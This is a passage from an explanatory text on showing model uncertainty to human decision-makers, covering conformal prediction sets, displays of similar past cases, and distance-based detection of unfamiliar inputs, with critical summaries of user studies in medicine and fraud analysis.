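Showing a full distribution around a model's probability brought no benefit in Marusich and colleagues' second experiment, although they had expected it to help and the bus results might suggest that a clinical model should do the same for its risk estimate. The 600 participants did the same income, credit and student tasks as in the first experiment. Half saw a single value for the model's probability, and half saw its spread across the 100 altered copies of each record. Within each half, some saw a needle on a dial and others saw dots. The needle display showed only the range of the spread, while the dots showed its shape.

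Accuracy didn't detectably differ between the single value and the spread (p = 0.60) or between the needle and the dots (p = 0.69). The time people took and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy didn't detectably differ either. With 300 people on each side of each comparison, the test statistics imply accuracy differences of about 0.04 standard deviations, and make a difference above roughly 0.2 unlikely. In the first experiment, showing any uncertainty had produced a gain of roughly 0.27.

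I think the two sets of results are consistent. A bus passenger chooses among many possible times, and the best one depends on the shape of the whole distribution. Someone guessing whether a student will pass only needs to know which answer is more likely, and a single probability is enough for that. Patient B's doctor could respond to a wide spread by calling a specialist, but the participants didn't have that option.

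What a spread shows also depends on how it was produced. A spread produced by slightly altering a patient's record shows how sensitive the model's estimate is to small changes in the measurements. If the estimate jumped when the blood reading crossed 40, this spread would be wide for Patient C, whose reading is 41. It might still be narrow for Patient B, who is unlike any patient in the model's records, because a model can give a steady answer even about such a patient.

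Accuracy alone doesn't show how people read such plots. Marusich and colleagues say that the few studies that show people uncertainty estimates, such as Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), tend to rely on qualitative or subjective assessments of behaviour. They also doubt that the displays in those studies were calibrated well enough to make clear how useful they could be.

### How a program builds a prediction set

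When a question has many possible answers, a program can show a set of them, called a prediction set, instead of a range. The share of sets that should contain the right answer is called the coverage. The usual method for building these sets is conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes its simplest form for a model that has already been trained.

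Suppose a model chooses among flu, bronchitis and pneumonia, and a hospital wants sets of diagnoses with 80% coverage. The hospital has kept the records of nine patients with known diagnoses out of the training data.

1. For each of the nine, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave the truth 95%, the score is 0.05. A high score means that the truth surprised the model. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.90.
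2. The program takes the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out patients and α is the share of sets allowed to miss the truth. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
3. For a new patient, the program scores every diagnosis in the same way and keeps those that score no more than 0.70. In other words, it keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

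| New patient | Flu | Bronchitis | Pneumonia | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 67% | 24% | 9% | Flu |
| E | 45% | 38% | 17% | Flu, bronchitis |
| F | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

The method works because nothing distinguishes the new patient from the other nine in advance. If the program ranked all ten patients by the score of their true diagnosis, the new patient would be equally likely to take any of the ten places (ignoring ties). In eight of those places, her score is no higher than the eighth-lowest held-out score, so her true diagnosis is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. An overconfident model gives many true diagnoses a low probability, which raises the cut-off score and makes the sets longer.

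Higher coverage also means longer sets. For 90%, the program would take the ninth score, 0.90, and keep every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%, so patient D's set would grow to flu and bronchitis. For 95%, it would need a tenth score, which it doesn't have, so it would have to list every diagnosis. Setting a 95% cutoff from the scores takes at least 19 held-out patients.

### What the coverage leaves out

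Coverage is an average over patients. If the sets contain the truth for 94% of 900 ordinary patients but only 54% of another 100, the overall coverage is (846 + 54)/1,000 = 90%. A doctor who reads "90%" beside the set of one of those 100 patients will trust it far too much. Calibrated scores have the same weakness. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the coverage guarantee may not hold for groups such as the cases with large sets.

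The average also holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. For an unfamiliar patient like B, a model might give the wrong diagnosis a 98% probability, and the set would then contain only that diagnosis.

A set built this way also cannot distinguish between Patients A, B and C. It depends only on the probabilities, and all three patients have 60% for "disease present" and 40% for "disease absent", so they get the same set at any cut-off.

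*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the further difficulty that a set doesn't show which of its members is more credible. With the 30% cut-off above, a patient with a 67% probability of flu and a 31% probability of bronchitis gets the same set as one with 49% and 48%. A perfect reasoner could recover some of the lost information if she knew how often each diagnosis was right when that set appeared, but few doctors would know that. A set adds little for someone who already sees a calibrated probability for every answer, so sets may be most useful when the probabilities are unreliable or too many to read.

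### Short lists against fixed lists

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on 450 people, with 50 in each combination of three tasks and three conditions. For each task, one group worked unaided, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a prediction set whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list as closely as they could and told participants the coverage. They generated the prediction sets with a refined version of the conformal method that aims to make them shorter.

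| Task | Possible answers | Model's top answer right | Average length of prediction set | Sets containing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object in a photograph | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94.1% |
| Naming the emotion in an online comment | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 91.8% |
| Classifying a name in a sentence | 10 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98.2% |

People were more accurate with prediction sets than with three fixed answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with prediction sets and 55.4% with three fixed answers. They were not consistently faster or slower. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method, whose sets averaged 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but fewer of the sets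 had only one answer.

The experiment didn't compare prediction sets with ordinary advice that carries a confidence score, so it doesn't show that sets are better. The fixed lists didn't indicate which of their three answers the model ranked first, whereas a prediction set with one member reveals the model's top answer. Some of the gain may therefore have come from seeing that answer. On the emotion and name tasks, people with prediction sets were less accurate than the model's top answer. On the photographs, which participants saw for only 0.22 seconds, every group, including the unaided one, was more accurate than the model.

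A model's weaknesses can also make its users less accurate. In the photograph task, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people working alone on several kinds of object that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries. On some others, such as backpacks and candles, they did better than either the model or unaided people.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no advice, the model's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a prediction set.

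Four of each person's photographs were ordinary, like those the model had learned from. The researchers had damaged the other 12 with heavy blur, artificial snow or artificial frost. People can often still recognise an object despite this damage, but it made the model much less accurate and its scores less reliable. For ordinary photographs, the sets had a target coverage of 95% and reached between 94.6% and 97.8% at every length. Of these sets, 56% contained at most one label, but almost 5% contained over 100.

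On the ordinary photographs, people who saw prediction sets did no better than people who saw other kinds of advice, and were less accurate than those who saw the top answers with scores. On the damaged photographs, the sets gave some advantage, especially when they were short. The coverage guarantee might not have held for these photographs, but most sets still contained the right label because they grew as the model's uncertainty increased. Scores that had been accurate on ordinary photographs had no similar mechanism to keep them accurate on damaged ones.

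Few studies have directly tested whether a richer display beats a confidence score. In this one, the answer depended on whether the score could be trusted. Participants don't seem to have noticed the difference in usefulness. When Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked how much participants would pay to keep their display for another round, the offers were similar for each kind of display, and if anything too low for the sets.

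The size of the advantage may not carry over to real use. The researchers picked 80 photographs to include equal numbers of easy and hard cases and of short and long sets, a mix that real cases may not match. Gradual damage such as blur tends to spread a model's probabilities more evenly across the possible answers, which lengthens the sets. But a model that gave a wrong answer a high probability in an unfamiliar case would produce a short set without the right answer, which would mislead users by looking reassuring.

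### Whether users may leave the set

In both of these experiments, people could choose an answer outside the set. Straitouri and colleagues (2023) proposed requiring users to choose from the set. A user's accuracy is then the coverage (how often the set contains the right answer) multiplied by how often she picks the right answer when it is there. Longer sets raise coverage but usually make her less likely to pick the right answer from those that contain it, because they include more wrong answers. Accuracy can therefore be highest at an intermediate length.

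| Coverage | Right choice when the set contains it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 75% | 74% |
| 95% | 84% | 80% |
| 85% | 90% | 77% |

Straitouri and colleagues devised a way to search for the coverage that makes an expert most accurate, but they tested it on simulated experts, as Cresswell and colleagues point out. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later compared real people who had to choose from the set with people who could pick any of 16 labels. According to Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, those restricted to the set tended to be more accurate when the model was well calibrated.

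The middle row of the table helps to explain why. A user restricted to the set gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the set omits the right answer in 5. If she could choose answers outside the set, she would gain at most those 5. But if she also went outside one in ten of the sets that contain the right answer, she would lose about 8 right answers, assuming she would otherwise have been as accurate with those sets as with the other good ones. Being able to choose outside the set therefore helps only a user who can tell which sets are wrong.

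Cresswell and colleagues found that people who were free to answer from outside the prediction set chose from within it at close to the set's stated coverage rate. For photographs, they chose from the set 95% of the time, when the stated coverage was 94%. When the set always had three answers, the figure was 97%. The researchers suggest that people can better judge when to trust a set if its length varies. But a matching rate doesn't show that people rejected the right sets. Someone who rejected 6 sets in 100 at random would also match a coverage of 94%, yet almost every set she rejected would contain the truth. If she couldn't tell good sets from bad, she would do better to always choose from the set.

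There are good reasons to let people choose an answer outside the set. A doctor who recognises a rare disease that the set omits would otherwise have to record a diagnosis she knows is wrong, and she would still be responsible for it. This danger is greatest with patients unlike those in the model's data, because the set may miss the right diagnosis more often than its stated coverage implies. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues also let their participants choose outside the set because even a wrong set can be a clue. A set containing only the wrong breeds of dog at least suggests that the picture shows a dog.

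Restricting users to a set of possible answers suits tasks where the cases resemble the held-out ones and users' reasons for choosing an answer outside the set are usually poor, but not tasks where the user's main job is to catch kinds of cases the model has never seen.

### Sets that the user helps to build

Some recent work avoids the choice between the two rules by asking the person to propose a set first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines the person's set with the model's predictions into one joint set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) states two conditions for such a set. The program should have a high probability of keeping the right answer if the person's set contains it, and a high probability of adding it if not. The user decides how strict each condition is, and the program looks for the smallest sets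 that meet both.

Suppose a doctor's own lists contain the right diagnosis for 80% of patients. If the program keeps it in 98% of those cases and adds it in 70% of the others, the joint sets contain it for 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70% = 92.4% of patients. The doctor with the rare diagnosis in mind is much better protected than if she had to choose from the model's list, because the program will rarely remove a correct suggestion.

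These conditions are harder to guarantee if the doctor and the program take turns. In a single exchange, she writes her list before seeing the program's reply, so lists from past cases are a fair guide to her next one. Her second list, however, depends on that reply, so a record of how she revised her lists with one program may not describe how she will revise them with another. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* concludes that calibration on past cases, which the whole conformal method depends on, is infeasible in this setting.

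## Similar past cases and their outcomes

Conformal prediction uses the records of past patients to decide how long a list of diagnoses should be, but the doctor never sees those records. A program can instead show her some of them. If 30 of the 50 past patients most like hers had the disease, she learns about as much as she would from a score of 60%. She can also look through the 50 records and judge whether those patients resemble hers.

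### From a patient to a count

To find similar cases, a program needs a trained model and a file of past cases with known outcomes.

1. It runs the new patient's measurements through the model and reads off her embedding. In a neural network, this is often the list of numbers in the last layer before the answer.
2. It computes the distance from her embedding to that of every case on file and keeps the k nearest cases, her neighbours.
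3. It counts the outcomes among the neighbours to get the neighbourhood composition.
4. It displays the count, the neighbours themselves, or both.

Suppose a new patient, G, has the very short embedding (2, 3), and the program measures distance in a straight line.

| Past patient | Embedding | Distance from G | Had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | (3, 3) | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | (4, 3) | 2 | Yes |
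| 4 | (2, 1) | 2 | No |
| 5 | (2, 5) | 2 | No |
| 6 | (3, 5) | 2.24 | No |

If k is 5, the program keeps patients 1 to 5, three of whom had the disease. Van der Waa and colleagues turn such a count into a confidence measure:

confidence = (|S+| − |S−|) / k

Here |S+| is the number of neighbours for whom the model's current advice would have been right, and |S−| is the number for whom it would have been wrong. If the model advises "disease present" for G, the measure is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Patients A, B and C also get 0.2, from (30 − 20)/50.

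The measure runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.2 means that the neighbours split 60% to 40% in favour of the advice, not that the advice has a 20% chance of being right. A negative value means that most of them contradict the advice. On a yes-or-no question, the model's own score can't be used to detect this, because the advice is always the answer that the model scores at 50% or more.

The count is based on the actual outcomes of the similar past cases. A past patient who had the disease counts in favour of "disease present" even if the model got her case wrong.

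A hospital can also keep the count up to date without retraining the model. Van der Waa and colleagues store a fixed number of cases and drop the oldest whenever a new one arrives. They tried this on an artificial task whose pattern changed abruptly after 100 cases. A version of the measure that gives closer neighbours more weight adapted almost as well as a random forest that they kept retraining.

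### Giving closer cases more weight

A plain count gives the fiftieth neighbour as much influence as the first. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, in *ICM* (2018), instead give each case a weight that falls with its distance, d:

weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The value of σ sets how quickly the weight falls. On the scale from −1 to 1, the measure becomes the total weight of S+ minus the total weight of S−, divided by the total weight of all the neighbours.

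In one version from 2020, σ is the distance to the nearest case not on the list, which is 2.24 for G. Neighbours at distance 1 then have a weight of 0.90, and those at distance 2 have 0.67. G's confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.30 because her two closest neighbours both had the disease.

Such a measure does not fall just because a patient's neighbours are all far away, as Patient B's are. Suppose another patient, H, has neighbours with the same outcomes as G's, but every distance is ten times as large. The nearest case off the list is also ten times as far away, so σ grows by the same factor, all the weights stay the same, and H gets 0.30, as G does.

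Keeping σ fixed at 2.24, much as the 2018 paper does, makes the problem worse. Because H is unlike any patient on file, even her two closest neighbours have a weight of only 0.00005 each. The other three have weights trillions of times smaller, so after the program divides by the total, the two closest have almost all the weight. Both had the disease, which gives H a confidence of 1.00, the highest possible.

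The program could divide by k instead of by the total weight. With σ fixed, G would then score 0.23 and H almost exactly zero. But a neighbourhood with evenly split outcomes also scores zero, and distant neighbours need a different response from split outcomes, as with Patients A and B. A display meant to show both problems has to show distance separately from outcomes.

### Which cases count as similar

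A designer has to choose how many neighbours to count. With two neighbours, the plain measure can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a tiny change in one blood test might move it from one extreme to the middle. Van der Waa and colleagues saw such jumps in their artificial data. With eight neighbours the jumps were smaller, but the weighted versions showed low confidence almost everywhere because the neighbourhoods included most of the stored cases.

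Small counts are also subject to chance. If A's 50 neighbours are like a random sample of patients with her measurements, 30 with the disease is compatible with a true rate of about 46 to 72%, while 6 out of 10 is compatible with about 31 to 83%. A doctor who sees "6 of 10" may not realise how wide that range is.

The designer must also choose how to measure similarity. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, studied this choice for a Dutch bank, where a model flags suspicious transactions and analysts check them. Their display plots each alert among similar past transactions, coloured to show which were fraudulent. But the model can treat two transactions that look alike very differently. If it first checks whether the amount exceeds $10,000, it may handle transfers of $9,900 and $10,100 differently even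 if they match in every other way.

Weerts and colleagues tried several ways of measuring the similarity between transactions. One compared the transactions' details. Another compared their SHAP values, which split a model's score into the contribution of each detail, so two transactions counted as similar if their details contributed to their scores in similar ways.

They tested these choices with a formula in place of real analysts. To simulate an analyst's confidence that an alert is fraud, the formula adds up 1/distance for the fraudulent neighbours and divides by the same sum for all the neighbours. If an alert has two fraudulent neighbours at distance 1 and three legitimate ones at distance 4, the simulated confidence is 2/(2 + 0.75) = 73%, whereas a plain count gives 40%. The researchers then checked whether ranking alerts by this figure put the actual fraud cases nearer the top than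 ranking them by the model's own score.

The simulated analyst mostly beat the model on the bank's data and two of the three public datasets. On the third public dataset, it did worse than the model on average and beat it only within a narrow range of k, the number of neighbours used. On the bank's data and one of the public datasets, it needed at least about 20 neighbours to beat the model. SHAP values were the best measure of similarity on three of the four datasets, and simulated analysts who ignored distance did worst on all four.

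These results show that the neighbours contain useful information, but not that people would extract it. Few analysts could compute a weighted average of 20 dots by eye. If the formula ranks alerts better than the model's score does, the bank could display the formula's result instead. Showing the neighbours is then useful only if a person will notice something in them that the formula misses. Four of the bank's analysts tried the display and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7 on average, but Weerts and colleagues didn't measure whether it changed the analysts' decisions.

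### What people think of the idea

Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed operators who supervise ships' autopilots and explained three confidence measures to them in plain language. One measure used similar past cases, another converted a network's raw values into probabilities in the usual way, and the third rescaled the model's scores to fit its past accuracy.

The operators best understood the measure based on past cases, and could most easily explain in their own words how it would work in a new situation. But they said they preferred the network's probabilities. They said judging confidence is hard in their work, so they expected a good measure to be complicated. Some wanted to combine the two measures because they thought past cases alone were too simple to be accurate.

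The operators' preference changed when they were shown realistic situations with an explanation from each measure: they now liked the explanations that referred to past cases best. Users' opinions of a measure may therefore depend on whether a designer asks about the method or about particular cases. The interviews didn't test whether any of the measures helped the operators decide when to take over from the autopilot.

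In an online survey by the same team, 40 people imagined a car that advised them to switch on its self-driving mode. They preferred a general summary of past experience to one that added a specific occasion when the advice was wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs, and argue that a display should include the contrary cases anyway. The participants may also have had a better reason, since one failure is weak evidence of how often the advice fails. But a doctor who skips the similar cases with the other outcome misses the part of the display most likely to correct her.

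### Physicians reading heartbeats

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* tests how physicians use similar past heartbeats to judge the heartbeat model described earlier. The program turns each beat into a 32-number embedding and finds the 50 beats with the closest embeddings among about 81,000 training beats. A bar chart shows how many of these neighbours belong to each of the four classes, and a row of dots shows them in order of similarity. The user can select any group of dots to overlay their recordings, which look like a single clean line if they match and a tangle if they don't.

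The designers decided against spacing the dots by their distance from the new beat because a distance between embeddings means nothing to a physician, and dots spaced this way often overlapped. The row of dots therefore looks the same whether the neighbours are close or far away, and a physician can notice a poor match only by looking at the recordings.

Eleven physicians and three medical students each used three displays, with a set of 12 beats for each display. One showed the model's answer, its probability, and highlights on the parts of the recording that most influenced the answer. Another showed the neighbours. The third, always used last, added an editor that let users stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and watch the neighbours change. The model was wrong on four of the 12 beats in each set.

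| Display | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

When shown the neighbours, participants accepted much less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the right advice. When shown the highlights, they agreed with wrong advice more often than with right advice.

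The participants' think-aloud comments suggest why. When using the highlights, seven of the 14 first leaned towards the correct answer, then found reasons for the model's incorrect answer. One began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then picked out features that looked normal enough.

Participants could compare the new beat with its neighbours. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal beats with a P wave (a small bump before the main spike). The new beat lacked one, as did the few neighbours with a particular rhythm disturbance, so the participant chose the rhythm disturbance and was right. A score computed from the number of neighbours of each type would have favoured the wrong answer, even if it was well calibrated. Eight participants reasoned this way at some point, using the neighbours to work out what the model was unsure about.

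The numbers are less reliable than the comments. With four wrong pieces of advice per display, a drop of 25 percentage points means that the average participant accepted one fewer. A single error that nearly everyone found convincing could produce most of that difference. The study reports no significance test. A rough calculation from the spread between participants, treating the two sets of results as independent, gives a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The choice of participants is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but this calculation doesn't account for the choice of beats.

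The comparison also changed two things at once, because participants who saw the neighbours no longer saw the highlights. Bansal and colleagues had found that highlights can make people less accurate when the advice is wrong, so removing them may have helped as much as adding the neighbours did. Nobody saw the probability by itself, so the study can't show that neighbours are better than a plain confidence score.

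Agreement also doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy. Participants who didn't accept the wrong advice often asked for more information about the beat or the patient instead of rejecting the advice outright. That may be the right response in a hospital, as it was for Patient C, but the study doesn't show how many of these cases they would eventually have diagnosed correctly. They were also explaining their thoughts to a researcher, which probably made them study the neighbours more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

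### Doctors diagnosing skin lesions

In a much larger experiment, seeing similar past cases did not help. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and their colleagues asked 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Participants worked through batches of 28 images, four for each diagnosis, and diagnosed each image first unaided and then with one of four displays.

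| Display | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Model's probability that the lesion was malignant | No gain | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar past images with their diagnoses | No gain | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Rose | 4.5 seconds |

Users could enlarge the past images to look at them properly. They enlarged few from the start, and even fewer as they went on.

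The seven probabilities seem to have improved people's accuracy by bringing it closer to the model's. The model's accuracy averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, and it should score about the same on batches with equal numbers of each. With the probabilities, the average participant therefore did about as well as someone who always accepted the most likely diagnosis.

Tschandl and Rinner also tested the effect of bad advice by taking images that the model had diagnosed correctly and rearranging the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. Among 155 participants, the median change in accuracy was +9.5 percentage points with the original probabilities and −6.3 points with the altered ones. Participants at every level of experience did worse with the altered probabilities than they had unaided.

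In this test, participants saw faulty advice only with the seven probabilities, not with past images, so the experiment can't show whether the images would have helped them catch the errors. The heartbeat study found its largest difference when the advice was faulty.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies showed neighbours in very different ways. For each skin lesion, the program retrieved the four most similar images from each of the seven diagnoses, so the 28 images were always evenly split, whether the model's uncertainty was low or high. The equivalent for Patient A would be a screen that always showed 25 patients with the disease and 25 without, so her doctor could not learn that the real split was 30 to 20.

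It would have been much more informative to take the nearest images regardless of diagnosis and count how many had each diagnosis. If 30 of the 50 nearest were melanomas, 15 were ordinary moles and 5 were other benign growths, the count would give probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%. These would probably resemble the model's own probabilities, which were its most helpful output. The skin experiment is therefore evidence against showing a fixed set of similar images, not against showing neighbourhood composition.

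The fixed set also left out the model's advice. In the heartbeat study, the tallest bar in the chart showed the model's answer. In the skin study, people who saw the past images had to work out an answer by comparing the lesion with seven groups of pictures. People who were right 64% of the time went without advice that was right about 78% of the time, so it isn't surprising that they gained less than people who could read the advice off the screen.

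The malignancy score failed for a similar reason. An 84% chance that a lesion is malignant narrows the seven diagnoses to three but doesn't help anyone choose among melanoma and the two other cancerous or precancerous conditions. Tschandl and Rinner suggest that the score might work better for deciding whether to take a biopsy. Whether a single number is more useful than a row of similar cases depends on whether it addresses the decision the user has to make.

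The effort of comparing cases also matters. A physician can see in a moment whether five heartbeats drawn on top of one another match. Comparing a lesion with 28 thumbnails takes much longer, especially on a phone, for which the researchers had designed their website. Because photographs of lesions can't usefully be overlaid, a display of neighbours may work better for signals than for images. Tschandl and Rinner leave open the possibility that another way of showing similar images would help.

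Finally, the studies measured different things. In a batch of 28 lesions, the model would get about 22 right and 6 wrong. A display that halved the number of wrong answers people accepted could improve at most three diagnoses per batch, whereas one that led people to follow good advice could improve many more. The heartbeat study counted agreement with wrong advice separately, so it could detect a benefit that would barely change overall accuracy.

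Neither study compared probabilities alone with the same probabilities plus a count and pictures of similar cases. That comparison would isolate what the similar cases add. To be informative, it would need to include many cases where the model's advice is wrong and let users ask for more tests, since looking at similar cases seems most likely to help in those situations.

### Examples of the predicted diagnosis

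Some displays show past cases only for the answer that the model favours. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) placed the model's diagnosis beside four chest X-rays that physicians had confirmed as showing that diagnosis. The user is supposed to recall what the condition looks like and check whether the new X-ray fits.

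The researchers tested the idea on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from 14 options. They received no advice on three X-rays, only the model's diagnosis on three, the diagnosis and a map of the areas that influenced it on three, and the diagnosis and the four examples on three. The model was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
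|---|---|---|
| No advice | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The paper calls the 70% accuracy with the examples the highest "overall", but that figure covers only the X-rays that the model diagnosed correctly. Combining the two columns gives an accuracy of about 55% with the examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Each figure in the middle column has a margin of error of about 12 points, so this is weak evidence that the examples helped.

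The examples made no visible difference when the model was wrong. Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians then fell back on their own expertise, because they did about as well as with no advice. But accuracy doesn't measure how often physicians accepted the model's wrong diagnosis. The X-rays were hard, and a physician who would have been wrong unaided could switch to the model's wrong answer without becoming less accurate.

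This kind of display probably would not catch many errors, because the four examples are all typical cases of the predicted diagnosis and nothing on the screen shows what the alternatives look like. The display leaves out what van der Waa and colleagues call S−. If the model confuses two conditions that look alike, its wrong diagnosis will come with four X-rays that do resemble the patient's. A doctor could tell the conditions apart more easily if she saw examples of both. In the heartbeat study, the participant who noticed the missing P wave needed to see both groups.

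When physicians had little confidence in their answers, they got about 30% right with the examples, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the map. Solomon and colleagues see this as a particular strength of their method. But the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so it may have changed which answers they felt unsure about. If the examples made them unsure of some correct answers, accuracy among low-confidence answers would rise even if no diagnosis improved.

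### When the neighbours mislead

Neighbours can mislead because their outcomes depend on something the file doesn't record. In the heartbeat data, some beats look almost identical but belong to different classes. The experts who labelled each beat had also seen the beats that came before and after it, while the model and its users saw only the one beat. Several participants couldn't understand why a neighbour had its label, and some thought the label was wrong.

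This confusion can be useful. One participant guessed correctly that the labels were probably right but that the model wasn't using all the information behind them. A physician who realises this can check the surrounding beats herself, which she would not have known to do from a score of 60%.

Some recorded outcomes are wrong. If 10% are wrong at random, a group of similar patients in which 95% truly had the disease will appear to have a rate of 86%, while a group with a true rate of 60% will appear to have a rate of 58%. Random errors therefore make clear cases look less certain but barely affect doubtful ones. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If doctors at a hospital have always missed a disease in young women, the records will show those women as healthy, and the next doctor to consult the records will feel reassured when there is reason to be suspicious.

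The true outcome of a past case is sometimes unknown. Weerts and colleagues point out that banks often never find out whether a suspicious transaction was money laundering, and recommend giving unverified cases their own colour. They also suggest showing how old each case is or letting users filter by age, because fraudsters change their methods.

An organisation's choice of which past cases to keep can also distort the count. Suppose 10 of the 100 past transactions most like a new one were fraudulent. To save space and have enough frauds to learn from, the bank keeps every fraudulent transaction but only one in ten legitimate ones. The file then holds 10 frauds and 9 legitimate transactions from that group, so an analyst will see a fraud rate of 53% instead of 10%. Weerts and colleagues list the effect of such sampling on users as a question for future research. A designer can correct the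 count by giving each legitimate case ten times the weight, but the screen will still show more frauds than legitimate transactions unless it also shows the weights.

Neighbours taken from the model's own training data can make the model look too reliable. Training adjusts the network until it classifies those cases correctly, which can pull even an odd-looking case towards others with the same label. Training doesn't adjust for new cases in this way, so the neighbours of a new case may agree with one another more than the outcomes of new patients in the same region would. A hospital can avoid this by retrieving neighbours from cases kept out of training, and can check the counts for calibration as it would any other score.

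Retrieving similar cases works least well for rare conditions. Only about 650 of the 81,000 training beats in the heartbeat study are fusion beats, and supraventricular beats (another rhythm disturbance) make up 2.7%. The model had not learned to separate these classes well, and it had to return 50 neighbours even when none were similar, so it sometimes retrieved beats that looked nothing like the new one.

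All 14 participants said they relied less on the model when the overlaid recordings varied a lot, which is a sensible reaction to a poor match. But when the neighbours looked wrong, participants didn't consider that the training data might contain too few beats of that kind, and they struggled to see why the model treated these beats as similar. They understood once the researchers explained it after the session. The study recommends telling users beforehand what the training data contain. A physician who knows that only one beat in 125 in the training data is a fusion beat is more likely to understand why the program found no good match for the beat she is examining.

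## Distance from the cases the model has seen

The heartbeat program always returned 50 neighbours, even for a rare beat with no close match, and its evenly spaced dots didn't show how far away those neighbours were. A distance curve shows this by plotting the distance from a case to its nearest past case, then to the second nearest, and so on.

### Reading the curve

A doctor can't interpret a distance of 4.8 between two embeddings unless she knows which distances are usual. A program can show her this by drawing the curves of several hundred past patients and shading the band that holds the middle 90% of them at each position. Those patients, like the neighbours, should come from outside the training data, or ordinary new patients may look unusual.

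Here are invented figures for Patients A and B and for another patient, J.

| Neighbour | Usual band | Patient A | Patient B | Patient J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.4–1.5 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 10th | 0.9–2.2 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 25th | 1.2–2.7 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 50th | 1.5–3.2 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

A's curve stays inside the band, and B's starts far above it. J has a few close neighbours, but the rest are much further away. If only three of her 50 neighbours are close, the other 47 outcomes in her count come from patients unlike her, and the three close records might even be her own earlier visits. A display that showed only the distance to the nearest case would make J look as familiar as A.

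The curve doesn't show how much less reliable the advice is for B. Her neighbours are several times as far away as A's, but the advice isn't necessarily several times as likely to be wrong. A hospital could check how often past advice was right at each distance, though it will have few cases at B's distance, for the same reason that the model has seen few patients like her.

### Unfamiliar cases that look familiar to the model

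A distance is informative only if the embedding places unfamiliar cases far from familiar ones. Park, Awadalla and colleagues tested this on three medical models in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021). One of their methods measures how far a case lies from the centre of each class at several layers of the network, allowing for how widely the class spreads in each direction. It flags cases that lie farther out than 95% of familiar cases.

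| Model | Unfamiliar data | Model's accuracy, familiar and unfamiliar | Unfamiliar cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Photographs of faces | 92%, no right answer exists | 100% |
| Skin lesions | Lesions from another collection | 92%, 74% | 10% |
| Lung sounds | Recordings from another stethoscope | 79%, 2% | 46% |
| Parkinson's disease | Healthy people imitating patients | 82%, 27% | 98% |

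The skin model classified every face as a vascular lesion, and the distance detected these errors perfectly. But the method flagged only 10% of lesion images from another collection, compared with the 5% of familiar images it is designed to flag. A second method flagged 26%. A doctor would probably notice a face without help but is less likely to notice that a lesion image came from a different source, which the distance often missed too.

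False alarms are another problem. Suppose that 10 of a hospital's next 1,000 patients are unfamiliar and the program flags all of them. It will also flag about 50 of the other 990, so five out of six warnings will concern ordinary patients. If it flags only 46% of the unfamiliar patients, about 10 out of 11 warnings will concern ordinary ones. Moving the limit outwards would reduce the false alarms but miss more patients like B.

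### The trust score

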